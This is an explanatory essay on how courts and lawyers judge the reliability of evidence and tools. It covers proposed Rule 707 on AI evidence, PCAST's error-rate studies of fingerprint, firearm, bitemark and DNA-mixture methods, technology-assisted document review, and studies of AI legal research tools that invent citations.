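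Now suppose the prosecutors produce a good test, in which the assistant identified the organiser in 190 of 200 similar investigations where the answer was already known. Its measured error rate is 5%, with a 95% upper confidence bound of about 8%. The note has no standard for judging whether that is low. The assistant's identification might be good enough to support other evidence, such as bank records that point to the same person, but most people would not want to convict on it alone. Rule 707 governs only whether the jury may hear the evidence, so the judge would have to admit or exclude it knowing that the jury might give it too much weight.

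The draft note is stricter about systems that nobody can explain. The judge should usually find that such a system's reliability has not been established. But a party can overcome this by providing both an expert's account of how developers trained the system and validation studies showing a low error rate. A large language model could therefore qualify even if nobody can trace how it reached an answer, provided somebody has tested it on the right kind of case.

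Under the preferred version, once an expert has satisfied the judge before trial, the party may present the output to the jury without the expert. The other side can offer contrary studies or show that the system has given inconsistent answers, but it has nobody to cross-examine. The draft note suggests that judges consider warning jurors that a machine's output can be wrong. Requiring an expert at trial would protect the other side better, but it would cost more, and Rule 707 would then add little to Rule 702.

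### A rule on hold

The committee did not advance the rule in May. Members agreed that the changes were large enough to require another round of public comment, and decided unanimously to consult AI specialists and practising lawyers first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

The next meeting was set for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to a notice from the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026), the federal courts' policy-making body. Its agenda was to include Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on deepfakes. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence* says the discussion would cover whether the two rules are needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching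 toward mothballing" the project, because of the burden on lawyers, the speed of the technology and the difficulty of defining AI.

Opponents of Rule 707 argue that it is redundant or premature. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already deal with sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026). The Department of Justice mainly argued that it was premature. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that the problem of parties offering AI evidence without an expert had yet to appear in court, and that judges could already require an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. Above the Law, a legal news site, likewise called the use of AI evidence without an expert "a problem that's not a problem", and reported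 that plaintiffs' class action lawyers and companies' in-house lawyers had both objected to the rule.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the May meeting that defenders were seeing such evidence. She was concerned about generative AI doing analysis that an expert would normally do, such as finding patterns and relationships in a phone's contents.

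Both sides have a stake because prosecutors often offer this kind of evidence and defenders have to answer it. The shortage of published rulings is weak evidence that the problem is rare. A defence lawyer who does not know that an AI system produced a chart of phone contacts will not object to it, and without an objection there is usually no ruling to publish. The redraft's notice requirement would help such lawyers even if judges rarely excluded anything.

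The argument that a new rule would be redundant is stronger where a judge is willing to demand an expert. But judges do not have to demand one, and Roth warned that a judge could currently admit an analytical conclusion from Cellebrite through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702. A short rule confirming that Rule 702's requirements still apply would settle this. It would also cause more pretrial disputes over whether a program counts as AI, and there may be many of these because so much office software contains some AI.

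### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes using the law of hearsay instead. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he argues that American evidence rules are mostly adequate for AI, except for testimony by non-experts. For example, no rule clearly stops a police officer from telling the jury that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

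Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as evidence that its content is true. If an officer testifies that a stranger in the street named the defendant as the killer, the jury cannot see the stranger questioned, so the judge usually excludes the testimony unless an exception applies. The federal rules define a statement as something a person says, writes or otherwise asserts, so the hearsay rule may not cover an officer who repeats ChatGPT's answer, even though this seems much the same as repeating the stranger's words. Under that definition, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that a location marker placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, because it came from the program rather than a person.

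Courts that treated AI statements as hearsay would exclude them by default. A judge could reject a chatbot's opinion about who committed a crime without holding a hearing on its training data and error rates. The rules would still let experts rely on AI output if others in their field reasonably rely on that kind of hearsay, and Rule 702 would apply to the experts' testimony.

The committee considered the hearsay rule a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But this also supports Bellin's case, since courts exclude hearsay when they cannot test it that way. The greater difficulty is that a plain hearsay rule would exclude a well-tested program along with a stranger's statement, even though the program may have a published error rate, which a stranger's honesty and memory do not. The law would need an exception for validated systems,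 and judges applying it would have to ask many of the questions in the Rule 707 note. The law would also need to distinguish an AI system's statement from an instrument's reading, or breath tests might become hearsay as well.

### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario is pursuing a written rule while the American project is stalled. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported on 3 November that the province's Civil Rules Committee had draft rules covering both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected that month. The American committee has put these subjects in separate drafts because whether a genuine facial recognition result is correct is a different question from whether an accurate-looking video is fabricated.

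The Ontario rules would cover only civil procedure, because criminal procedure in Canada is a federal matter, so they would not apply to the kind of criminal case that worries American defenders. Rule 707 would apply in both civil and criminal trials, but only in federal courts. State courts hear most American criminal cases. They often use the federal rules as a model, but each state would decide whether to copy this one.

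## Fingerprints, firearms and DNA software: measuring error rates

When courts admit a method because earlier courts admitted it, the method can go untested for a long time. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit, for example, put its error rate at one in 11 million cases because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. That figure is accurate only if every mistake was discovered, and examiners seldom learn the right answer in a real case.

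In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers, reviewed the evidence for this and similar methods. By then DNA tests had cleared 342 convicted people. About half had been convicted partly on expert testimony that used poorly tested methods or made invalid claims of accuracy.

### Foundational validity and validity as applied

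The review covered methods that compare features, such as the ridges of two fingerprints or the scratches on two bullets, to decide whether they came from the same source. Some of these methods follow rules precise enough for a machine to apply. Others are subjective, because an examiner decides which features matter and how similar they must be to count as a match.

PCAST said a method needs foundational validity, meaning evidence that it can in principle be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with a measured error rate. "Reproducible" means different examiners get the same result. Accuracy covers both sensitivity, the share of same-source pairs that examiners identify, and the false positive rate, the share of different-source pairs that they wrongly identify as same-source.

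Nobody can directly inspect an examiner's judgement, so PCAST required black-box studies for subjective methods. In these studies, researchers score examiners' answers on samples of known origin without looking at how the examiners reached them. The samples should be as poor in quality as those in real cases, and the examiners must not know the correct answers. Researchers should fix their analysis in advance and share their data. People with no stake in the outcome should run or oversee the study, and separate groups should reach similar results.

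Validity as applied concerns the particular case. The examiner must have passed realistic tests of their own skill and followed the method, and must not claim more accuracy than the studies support. New Jersey's courts had made a similar distinction between the Alcotest model and each police station's unit.

An appendix to the report says that a false positive rate "should certainly be less than 5 percent", and perhaps much lower, depending on the use. This is closer to a pass mark than anything in the federal rule on expert testimony. But 5% is a lenient outer limit, because a method with that rate would wrongly implicate one in 20 innocent people whose samples examiners compared.

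### Two tests of fingerprint examiners

A latent print is a mark left by accident, often smudged or incomplete, which an examiner compares with a clear print taken from a known person. FBI scientists and their collaborators published the first large black-box study of these comparisons in 2011. They gave 169 examiners 100 pairs each from a pool of 744. In 520 of the pairs, both prints came from the same source. The other 224 pairs had prints from different sources. To find close lookalikes for these, the researchers searched a database of 58 million fingerprints, as police do when looking for a suspect.

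The examiners made six false identifications in 3,628 comparisons and correctly identified 92.5% of the same-source pairs. About seven months later, 75 of them re-examined some of the pairs and made no false identifications in 476 comparisons, even though the researchers had given four of the falsely identified pairs back to the examiners who had made those errors.

The Miami-Dade police department's study, completed in 2014, had much worse results, with 42 false identifications in 995 comparisons. In 35 of them the examiner seemed to have made a clerical error, but the researchers could not be certain. PCAST kept those errors in the main figure because researchers should not drop results after seeing them, and a clerical error can also send the wrong person to prison.

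The table gives PCAST's figures for different-source pairs, leaving out inconclusive answers. It includes the main study of firearm examiners, who compare marks on ammunition.

| Study | False positives | Rate | 95% upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, fingerprints | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33% (1 in 306) |
| FBI, repeat test | 0 of 476 | 0% | 0.63% (1 in 160) |
| Miami-Dade, fingerprints | 42 of 995 | 4.2% | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
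| Miami-Dade, without apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 0.7% | 1.4% (1 in 73) |
| Ames Laboratory, firearms | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5% | 2.2% (1 in 46) |

The Miami-Dade study's false-positive rate is about 25 times the FBI study's, even though its different-source pairs should have been easier because its researchers had not searched for lookalikes. PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was foundationally valid, although one of the two studies it considered good had an upper bound above 5%. It wanted jurors to hear the upper bounds from both studies. In an online experiment, mock jurors had guessed that examiners declare a false match about once in 5.5 million comparisons.

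Later work supports the lower figure. In 2025 a team including Austin Hicklin, who had worked on the original FBI study, reported a new test of 156 examiners. The examiners made false identifications on about 0.2% of pairs from different sources, and one examiner made most of those errors.

### A second examiner

Laboratories usually have a second examiner check an identification. The Department of Justice suggested to PCAST that one could multiply the two examiners' error rates. Using the FBI study's figures, this would give about one error in 365,000. PCAST objected that a difficult pair of prints may fool both examiners, just as separate programming teams can make the same mistake.

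Some evidence suggests that having a second examiner check the work helps. Five of the six false positives in the FBI study involved pairs that most other examiners correctly excluded. In Miami-Dade, second examiners looked at 15 of the 42 false identifications and repeated none of them. But with only 15 trials, the upper confidence bound on the repeat rate is about 18%.

The examiner who verifies a match often knows what the first examiner decided. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a latent print from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer in Oregon. The examiner had reinterpreted five of the seven features first marked on the latent print to fit Mayfield's. FBI scientists later found that examiners changed their markings in this way in more than 90% of identifications, though the great majority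 of those identifications were correct. Since the Madrid error, the FBI has required examiners to record what they see in the latent print before they look at a suspect's. PCAST wanted every laboratory to adopt this rule.

### Firearm tests that gave hints

A gun leaves fine scratches on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires. Examiners compare these under a microscope to decide whether ammunition from a crime scene came from a particular gun. Until recently, many studies of their accuracy had a serious flaw. In a typical one, researchers fired bullets from ten guns, gave examiners samples from all ten, and asked them to match each bullet to its gun. The right gun was always among the ten, so an examiner could do well by picking the closest match.

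Across four studies in which the correct gun was always among the options, examiners made only two false matches in more than 10,000 answers. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, a military laboratory, compared this design to a Sudoku puzzle, in which each answer helps to fill in the next. Researchers in Miami-Dade then left out the correct gun for two of the 15 samples in each test. On those two samples, about one definite answer in 49 was wrong, and examiners called 42% of the comparisons inconclusive.

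The centre helped to fund a better study by the Ames Laboratory, a government research laboratory with no ties to the police. The researchers used 25 new pistols of the same model and gave 218 examiners 15 separate comparisons each. Ten of the 15 involved different guns, but the examiners did not know this. The rate in the table is based on their 22 false positives.

Five examiners made 20 of those 22 errors. Each examiner in the study had about ten comparisons involving different guns, so these five were wrong in roughly 40% of theirs, while the other 213 made two errors in more than 2,100 comparisons. The 1.5% average therefore describes hardly anyone in the study. A court needs to know which group its witness resembles, and only a demanding test of that witness could show this.

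PCAST decided in 2016 that firearm comparison fell short of foundational validity because there was only one well-designed study, run by the Ames Laboratory. The laboratory later ran a larger study with the FBI, which Monson, Smith and Peters published in 2023. In 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners, the false positive rates were about 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. This is a useful replication, although PCAST had asked for studies by separate groups and the same laboratory ran both. The new rates also depend heavily on how one counts inconclusive answers.

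### Counting inconclusive answers

In the first Ames study, examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly eliminated the gun in 1,421, wrongly identified it in 22 and called 735 inconclusive. The same data can produce three error rates:

| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | Errors | Comparisons counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 22 | 1,443 | 1.5% (1 in 66) |
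| Include them as acceptable answers | 22 | 2,178 | 1.0% (1 in 99) |
| Count them as errors | 757 | 2,178 | 35% (about 1 in 3) |

PCAST preferred to leave inconclusive answers out when calculating error rates, because evidence against a defendant usually comes from a definite answer. It gave the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers, ten false positives and no correct results in 1,000 tests. Counting all 1,000 tests would give an error rate of 1% and hide that every definite answer was wrong.

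Including them is also defensible if the researchers calculate sensitivity in the same way. Suppose examiners report an identification in 98% of all same-gun comparisons and in 1% of all different-gun comparisons. An identification is 98 times as likely when the gun is the right one as when it isn't. Jurors need to know that ratio. In PCAST's example, the method never makes a correct identification, so the same calculation would show that its identifications were worthless.

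Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argue that an inconclusive answer can be a mistake if the marks contain enough information to decide. An examiner who knows that a comparison is part of a test can also avoid errors by calling every hard case inconclusive. But the 35% figure goes too far, since some marks are too poor to interpret and an inconclusive answer does not accuse anyone. Some laboratories make it very hard for examiners to eliminate a gun. In one FBI study, examiners called 97% of different-gun comparisons inconclusive.

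In the 2023 study, about two thirds of the comparisons of bullets from different guns were inconclusive. Leaving them out raises the false positive rate for bullets from 0.7% to about 2%, close to the rate in the first study. Researchers should publish all the counts so that a court can see how often examiners reached no conclusion.

### Why bitemarks failed

Bitemark examiners compare an injury on skin with a suspect's teeth. Levon Brooks and Kennedy Brewer were convicted of separate child murders almost entirely on such testimony. Each spent more than 13 years in prison before DNA identified the real killer, who confessed to both crimes.

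Bitemark examiners struggle even to tell whether an injury is a bite. In one study, 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries. For only four injuries did they all agree on whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion. In another study, researchers used a machine to make bites in the skin of live pigs. When the researchers left the correct set of teeth out of a comparison, certified examiners named a wrong set 17% of the time. PCAST found bitemark comparison far from valid and advised against spending much money on trying to improve it.

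Defenders of bite-mark analysis had argued that everyone's teeth are unique. A widely cited 1984 paper calculated that the chance of two bites sharing the same measurements was less than one in six trillion, but it assumed that the measurements were unrelated. Other researchers compared 344 sets of teeth and found 32 matches on five teeth, where that model predicted almost none. Even if everyone's teeth were unique, skin would still stretch and distort the marks. Fingerprints and guns might also be unique, but an examiner can still confuse two that look alike.

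### The case against PCAST

The FBI replied on the day the report came out. In its *Comments on* the report, it accepted the need for high standards but said that PCAST had created its own criteria, applied them inconsistently, and overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet them. The National District Attorneys Association (NDAA, 2016) accused PCAST of bias and said that several of the council's members had a stake in the outcome.

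Prosecutors also questioned whether scientific standards should apply at all. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) describes a letter to President Obama from the association's president, who argued that these methods need not meet the standard for scientific validity because they are partly technical or specialised knowledge.

The Department of Justice developed this argument in a later statement. It rejected PCAST's claim that comparing patterns is a kind of measurement. In the international vocabulary of measurement, a measurement produces a quantity, but a fingerprint examiner's conclusion is a word such as "identification". The department also denied that black-box studies are the only way to establish an error rate, and pointed out that the official notes to the federal rule allow an expert to rely on experience.

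Testing is still necessary even if the department is right about the definition of measurement. IDx-DR, the retinal screening software, also reports a category rather than a quantity, and its makers still had to find out how often it was wrong. Researchers can score a statement that a bullet came from a particular gun because it is either true or false. Experience is a poor substitute for testing when nobody tells examiners the right answer afterwards.

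Critics said PCAST had missed important studies, so it asked for them (PCAST, 2017). It received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. In December 2016, the Department of Justice told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer. Fingerprint specialists had compared their work with medicine, where doctors often act on experience. PCAST replied that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, while a forensic expert's evidence can be used against people without their consent.

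The critics had a stronger case on the details of PCAST's criteria. Requiring two good studies instead of one is somewhat arbitrary, and a flawed study can still contain useful information. Stephen Bunch, for example, later used his 2003 test of eight FBI firearm examiners to estimate that their false positive rate was at most 4.3%. PCAST left judges to decide whether one good study, supported by weaker ones, was enough.

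### What examiners may now tell a jury

Courts have mostly kept admitting evidence from these methods but have restricted what examiners can say about it. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), a chapter in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* for federal judges, explains that a judge can admit the testimony, admit it with limits or exclude it. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a judge in Washington allowed a firearm examiner to say only that the gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. In *United States v. Shipp* (2019), a federal judge in New York did not let an examiner declare a match.

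The Department of Justice listed ten court opinions that cited the PCAST report to support limits on firearm evidence. The department's own rules forbid fingerprint examiners from testifying that two prints came from the same source "to the exclusion of all other sources". Since 2023, the official note to the federal rule has advised forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty if their method is subjective.

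Jurors who hear more cautious wording still don't learn how often examiners are wrong. "Cannot be excluded" could describe a weak resemblance shared by thousands of guns or a very close match, and some jurors will take it to mean a match. PCAST wanted examiners to report the measured error rates. In 2018, Koehler doubted that any court had given jurors those rates for firearms.

Good information about the individual witness is also scarce. The National Academies guide reports concerns that existing proficiency tests do not resemble real crime-scene samples. PCAST noted that the president of the leading American testing company had said publicly that "Easy tests are favored by the community". A better approach is to slip test samples into ordinary casework, so that examiners do not know when they are being tested. The Houston Forensic Science Center had begun doing this for firearms by 2016.

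### DNA mixtures

DNA comparison is much more reliable when the sample comes from one person. A laboratory measures short stretches of DNA at many places on the genome where the length varies between people. Most people have two versions, called alleles, at each place, one from each parent. The chance that two unrelated people match at every place is tiny, so the main risk is a laboratory mistake. German police spent years hunting a woman whose DNA had turned up at more than 40 crime scenes because she had contaminated the swabs at the factory where she worked.

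A stain from three or more people is much harder to interpret. Their alleles overlap, and some may be too faint to detect. The laboratory process also creates small false peaks that look like alleles. Examiners used to decide for themselves which peaks to count. In one American murder case, a prosecutor told the jury that the chance of a coincidental match was 1 in 1.1 billion. A later analysis put it closer to 1 in 2. When Texas laboratories recalculated old results with revised methods in 2015, one figure changed from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36.

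Knowledge of the case could also influence the result. Two experts who knew that prosecutors needed DNA evidence to support a witness concluded that a suspect could have contributed to a DNA mixture. When researchers gave the same data to 17 other experts without telling them about the case, only one agreed, and 12 excluded the suspect.

Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele replace much of this judgement with calculation. They report a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the same laboratory result:

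likelihood ratio = chance of the result if the suspect contributed ÷ chance of the result if an unknown person contributed instead

A ratio of 1,000 means that the result is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if they did not. As with a voice match, the odds that the suspect contributed also depend on the other evidence, so a ratio of 1,000 does not mean odds of 1,000 to 1. If 100,000 people were equally likely to have left the DNA before the test, the result raises the chance that it was the suspect to only about 1%.

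### Testing a likelihood ratio

Likelihood ratios have no reference standard like the known alcohol samples used to check breath testers. A laboratory can mix DNA from three known volunteers, but it cannot make a sample whose true likelihood ratio is 5,000, because the ratio depends on the program's assumptions as well as on the sample.

Suppose the suspect has alleles 12 and 15 at one place on the genome, but the stain shows only a 12. If the suspect contributed, the test must have missed the 15. One program estimates the chance of this at 10% and another at 30%. For simplicity, suppose both give a 2% chance of seeing the result if a stranger contributed instead. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a ratio of 5 for one program and 15 for the other. The programs multiply the ratios from different places, so the same result at four places would give totals of 625 and 50,625, and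 both might be reasonable answers from the same data.

Laboratories can still test whether the programs distinguish people who contributed to a DNA mixture from people who did not. They make mixtures from known people's DNA, then use the program to compare each mixture with the profiles of contributors and non-contributors. The program should usually give contributors likelihood ratios well above 1 and non-contributors ratios below 1.

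They can also check whether the ratios are too large. If a program's assumptions are right, the ratios it gives to non-contributors should average 1, so no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should receive a ratio of 1,000 or more. A program that gives such a ratio to 20 in 1,000 is overstating the evidence. This check becomes impractical for the huge ratios that prosecutors sometimes present. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one non-contributor in a billion gets a ratio of a billion would take three billion independent trials in which no non-contributor got one. A computer can simulate three billion people's DNA profiles, but the trials are not independent if those profiles are all compared with the same few mixtures.

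PCAST accepted the leading programs only within the range that published tests covered. They appeared reliable for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA, provided the sample was large enough. For mixtures of four people, PCAST found two TrueAllele studies, with 7 and 17 distinct mixtures, and two STRmix studies, with 2 and 3. The programs' own developers had done most of the research.

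A New York murder case showed why the range matters. STRmix and TrueAllele gave different answers on whether the defendant had contributed about 1% of the DNA in a sample from under the victim's fingernail. The judge excluded the prosecution's STRmix evidence, and the defendant was later acquitted. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, told PCAST that his program did not need such testing because its method could not mathematically implicate the wrong person. PCAST disagreed because correct mathematics can still give a wrong answer if the assumptions about faint or missing alleles are wrong. John Buckleton, a developer of STRmix, agreed that testing was necessary.

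Buckleton had also told PCAST that laboratories had analysed many more mixtures than they had published. In a 2021 draft review of DNA mixture interpretation, NIST concluded that there was still not enough public data for outsiders to assess how reliable the methods were, including the software. NIST also said that a likelihood ratio is not a measurement and has no single correct value. Neither point meant that the programs were inaccurate. A laboratory might have good evidence for its own use of a program, but a defence lawyer could not check that evidence.

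### State v. Pickett and the source code

PCAST had separated two questions, whether a program's method is valid and whether the software carries it out correctly. The second question reached a New Jersey appeals court in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors in a murder case wanted to use TrueAllele's analysis of DNA mixtures, and the defence asked to examine the program's roughly 170,000 lines of source code. TrueAllele's owner said the code was a trade secret and offered an inspection only under strict conditions.

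The court gave the defence access to the code and related development documents, under an order protecting the company's secrets. The defence could then use its experts' findings when the trial judge decided whether to admit the evidence. The judges did not think published validation studies were enough, partly because people connected with the program had written many of them. They also had precedents for finding errors by reviewing code. New Jersey's review of the Alcotest had found the mistake that appeared only after a third breath, and a review of New York City's own DNA program had found that it discarded some data without telling the user.

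Reading the code can reveal faults that testers would never think to look for. But to find out whether a 10% chance of a missing allele is realistic for a faint stain from four people, a laboratory has to make similar stains and check the program's results.

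## Lawyers' tools: measured document review and unmeasured legal research

Lawyers who question DNA software in court also rely on software in their own work. For more than a decade they have used programs to pick out the documents they must hand over in a lawsuit, and they often estimate how many the programs missed. Many now also ask AI tools what the law is, but far less evidence exists about how often the answers are wrong or incomplete, and the profession relies on each lawyer to check them.

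### Estimating what a search missed

Before an American civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A company may hold millions of emails, too many for its lawyers to read. In technology-assisted review, a lawyer marks some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses those decisions to rank or sort the rest. The lawyers can then discard, unread, the documents that the software rates least likely to be relevant.

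Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search finds, like the sensitivity of a medical test. If it is low, the other side never sees some of the evidence. Precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant, like a test's positive predictive value. If it is low, someone has to read a lot of irrelevant documents.

Lawyers can measure precision by reading what the search selected. Recall is harder because it depends on documents that nobody has read, so they read a random sample of the discards. Suppose a company has a million emails and the review selects 50,000, of which 40,000 are relevant. Precision is 80%. The lawyers then read 2,400 of the 950,000 discarded emails and find 24 relevant ones, or 1%. This suggests that the search missed about 9,500 relevant emails, so

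recall = 40,000 ÷ (40,000 + 9,500) ≈ 81%.

The estimate is rough, and a smaller sample makes it much rougher:

| Discarded emails read | Relevant ones found | Estimated recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 | 4 | 80% | 61% to 94% |
| 2,400 | 24 | 81% | 74% to 87% |
| 9,600 | 96 | 81% | 78% to 84% |

Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, complain that vendors advertise a sample of 385 documents as accurate to within 5 percentage points and one of 2,400 as accurate to within 2. Those margins apply to the share of the pile that is relevant, not to recall. In the example, an error of half a percentage point in that share would change the number of missed emails by 4,750.

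Lawyers can also measure the wrong thing. If a keyword search finds 70% of the relevant documents, the software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the ones it finds, overall recall is only 42%. A lawyer who reported the software's 80% would leave out the keyword search and the human review, which together account for most of the missed documents. The people who read the sample also should not know how the software classified each document, or they may simply agree with it.

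### Software against human reviewers

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote what appears to be the first court opinion approving technology-assisted review. He relied on studies suggesting that the older methods were worse than lawyers believed.

David Blair and M. E. Maron published one of these studies in 1985. They had experienced lawyers and paralegals search 40,000 documents about an accident on San Francisco's rail system, using keywords and other techniques. The searchers were supposed to find at least 75% of the relevant documents and thought they had done so. On average, their searches found 20%.

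In 2010, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot reported that two computer systems matched an earlier human review at least as closely as a second group of people did. But human reviewers agreed with each other only about 70% to 75% of the time, so the earlier review was a weak reference standard.

In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared software-assisted document review with human review. Their data came from a NIST research programme in which teams searched the same collection of Enron emails, and a senior lawyer settled disputes about which were relevant. The software-assisted teams averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, against 59.3% and 31.7% for human reviewers. People working with the software had to read only 1.9% of the documents on average. The difference in precision was far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically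 significant. Grossman and Cormack had chosen the two teams, out of 11, that they thought most likely to beat human reviewers. Their study is good evidence that some software-assisted methods can do at least as well as people, but it provides little evidence about other products.

These disagreements between reviewers also limit how high a measured score can go. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert reviewed a whole collection and a second expert graded the results independently, the first would score about 65% on both recall and precision. To score 95%, a review would therefore often have to match a particular lawyer's judgments.

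### Court approval without a pass mark

In Da Silva Moore, five women accused a public relations company of discrimination. Both sides accepted that software could search the company's three million emails, but they disagreed about how. The company wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at an estimated $5 each. Peck refused to fix a cut-off before anyone knew how many relevant documents it would exclude.

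The approved plan had seven rounds of training, followed by a check of 2,399 randomly chosen discards. The company agreed to show the plaintiffs the documents it had used to train the software, except privileged ones. The plaintiffs objected that the plan set no limit on how many relevant documents the final sample could contain. Peck replied that the decision to retrain the software would not depend on the number alone, since one highly damaging email among the discards might require it and several that repeated known facts might not.

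The plaintiffs also argued that the software had to satisfy the Daubert test for expert evidence. Peck disagreed, because a trial court would judge each email on its own merits, however the company had found it. His reasoning is sound for the emails that the search finds, but the Daubert questions about testing and error rates still help in judging what it may have missed. Grossman and Cormack recommend that courts use them for that purpose.

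Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, Peck (2015) wrote that a party's right to use technology-assisted review was now settled, or "black letter law". He approved a protocol that required each side to sample the documents it had discarded and disclose the recall estimated from that sample, but again set no minimum. He also warned that holding software to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review would discourage lawyers from using it.

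In England, Matthews (2016) approved the method in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, a dispute involving 3.1 million documents. Reading them all would have cost at least several million pounds, while estimates for the software ranged from about £182,000 to £469,000, plus monthly hosting fees. The claims were worth tens of millions. Both sides had agreed to the plan, and the trial was more than a year away, leaving time to try another method if the software did badly. On accuracy, Matthews drew on the American case and a 2015 Irish case, both of which had relied on Grossman and Cormack's 2011 comparison. The three rulings are therefore weaker evidence than three separate tests would be.

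Parties commonly aim for recall of about 70% to 80%, a range that Grossman and Cormack say certain methods can achieve. In a 2018 chicken price-fixing case, a federal court in Chicago adopted a protocol that treated recall in this range as consistent with an adequate review. The protocol also covered manual review, which courts had long assumed to be accurate (Bauer 2018). Some parties want higher recall, as in *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems, Inc.*, where the company stopped at 85% and its opponent asked the court to order it to produce more documents.

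Courts accept missed documents because the rules require a reasonable search at a cost proportionate to the case. In the example above, reading all 950,000 discards at $5 each would cost $4.75 million, or $500 for each relevant email the search missed. That expense might be worthwhile in a billion-dollar fraud case, but not in a dispute over $100,000.

Lawyers are now testing generative AI for the same job. A case study for the law firm Redgrave reported 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision for a generative tool, against 64.4% and 39.2% for a process using older machine learning. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) shows that the comparison was unfair because human reviewers had removed documents only from the older tool's selection. Each relevant document they wrongly removed lowered that tool's recall. When both processes included the human step, or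 neither did, the difference essentially vanished. The mistake could be found and corrected because both processes were scored on the same measures.

### Invented cases in court filings

Legal research means finding the statutes and court decisions that bear on a question. In March 2023, Roberto Mata's lawyers in an injury suit against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had checked a case only by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. When the court demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He did not object to lawyers using AI, but he faulted these lawyers for failing to check the citations and for standing by them after others questioned whether the cases existed.

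Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It listed about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), which sells legal software.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mostly counts rulings in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. The true number of filings containing such material must be larger, because some go unnoticed and others never lead to a ruling. The database also cannot show how often AI research goes wrong, since nobody knows how many filings involved AI. The total could rise because more people use these tools or judges look harder for mistakes, even if the tools are improving.

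Judges have imposed much harsher penalties than the fine in Mata. A federal judge in New York ended a case over false AI citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

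Many errors are subtler than an invented case. Cronkite News (2025) reported that an Arizona judge found 12 of the 19 cases cited in one brief to be "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real decisions but included quotations that were not in them. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI.

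### The Stanford test and a later comparison

Legal publishers offered a technical remedy called retrieval-augmented generation. The tool first searches a database of real legal documents, then gives the results to a language model along with the question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these products in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that they could not pick ones the tools got wrong. The questions included bar exam problems, disagreements between courts, recently changed law and questions based on a false assumption. The researchers graded every answer by hand, counting it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point. Another grader independently assessed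 48 answers and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
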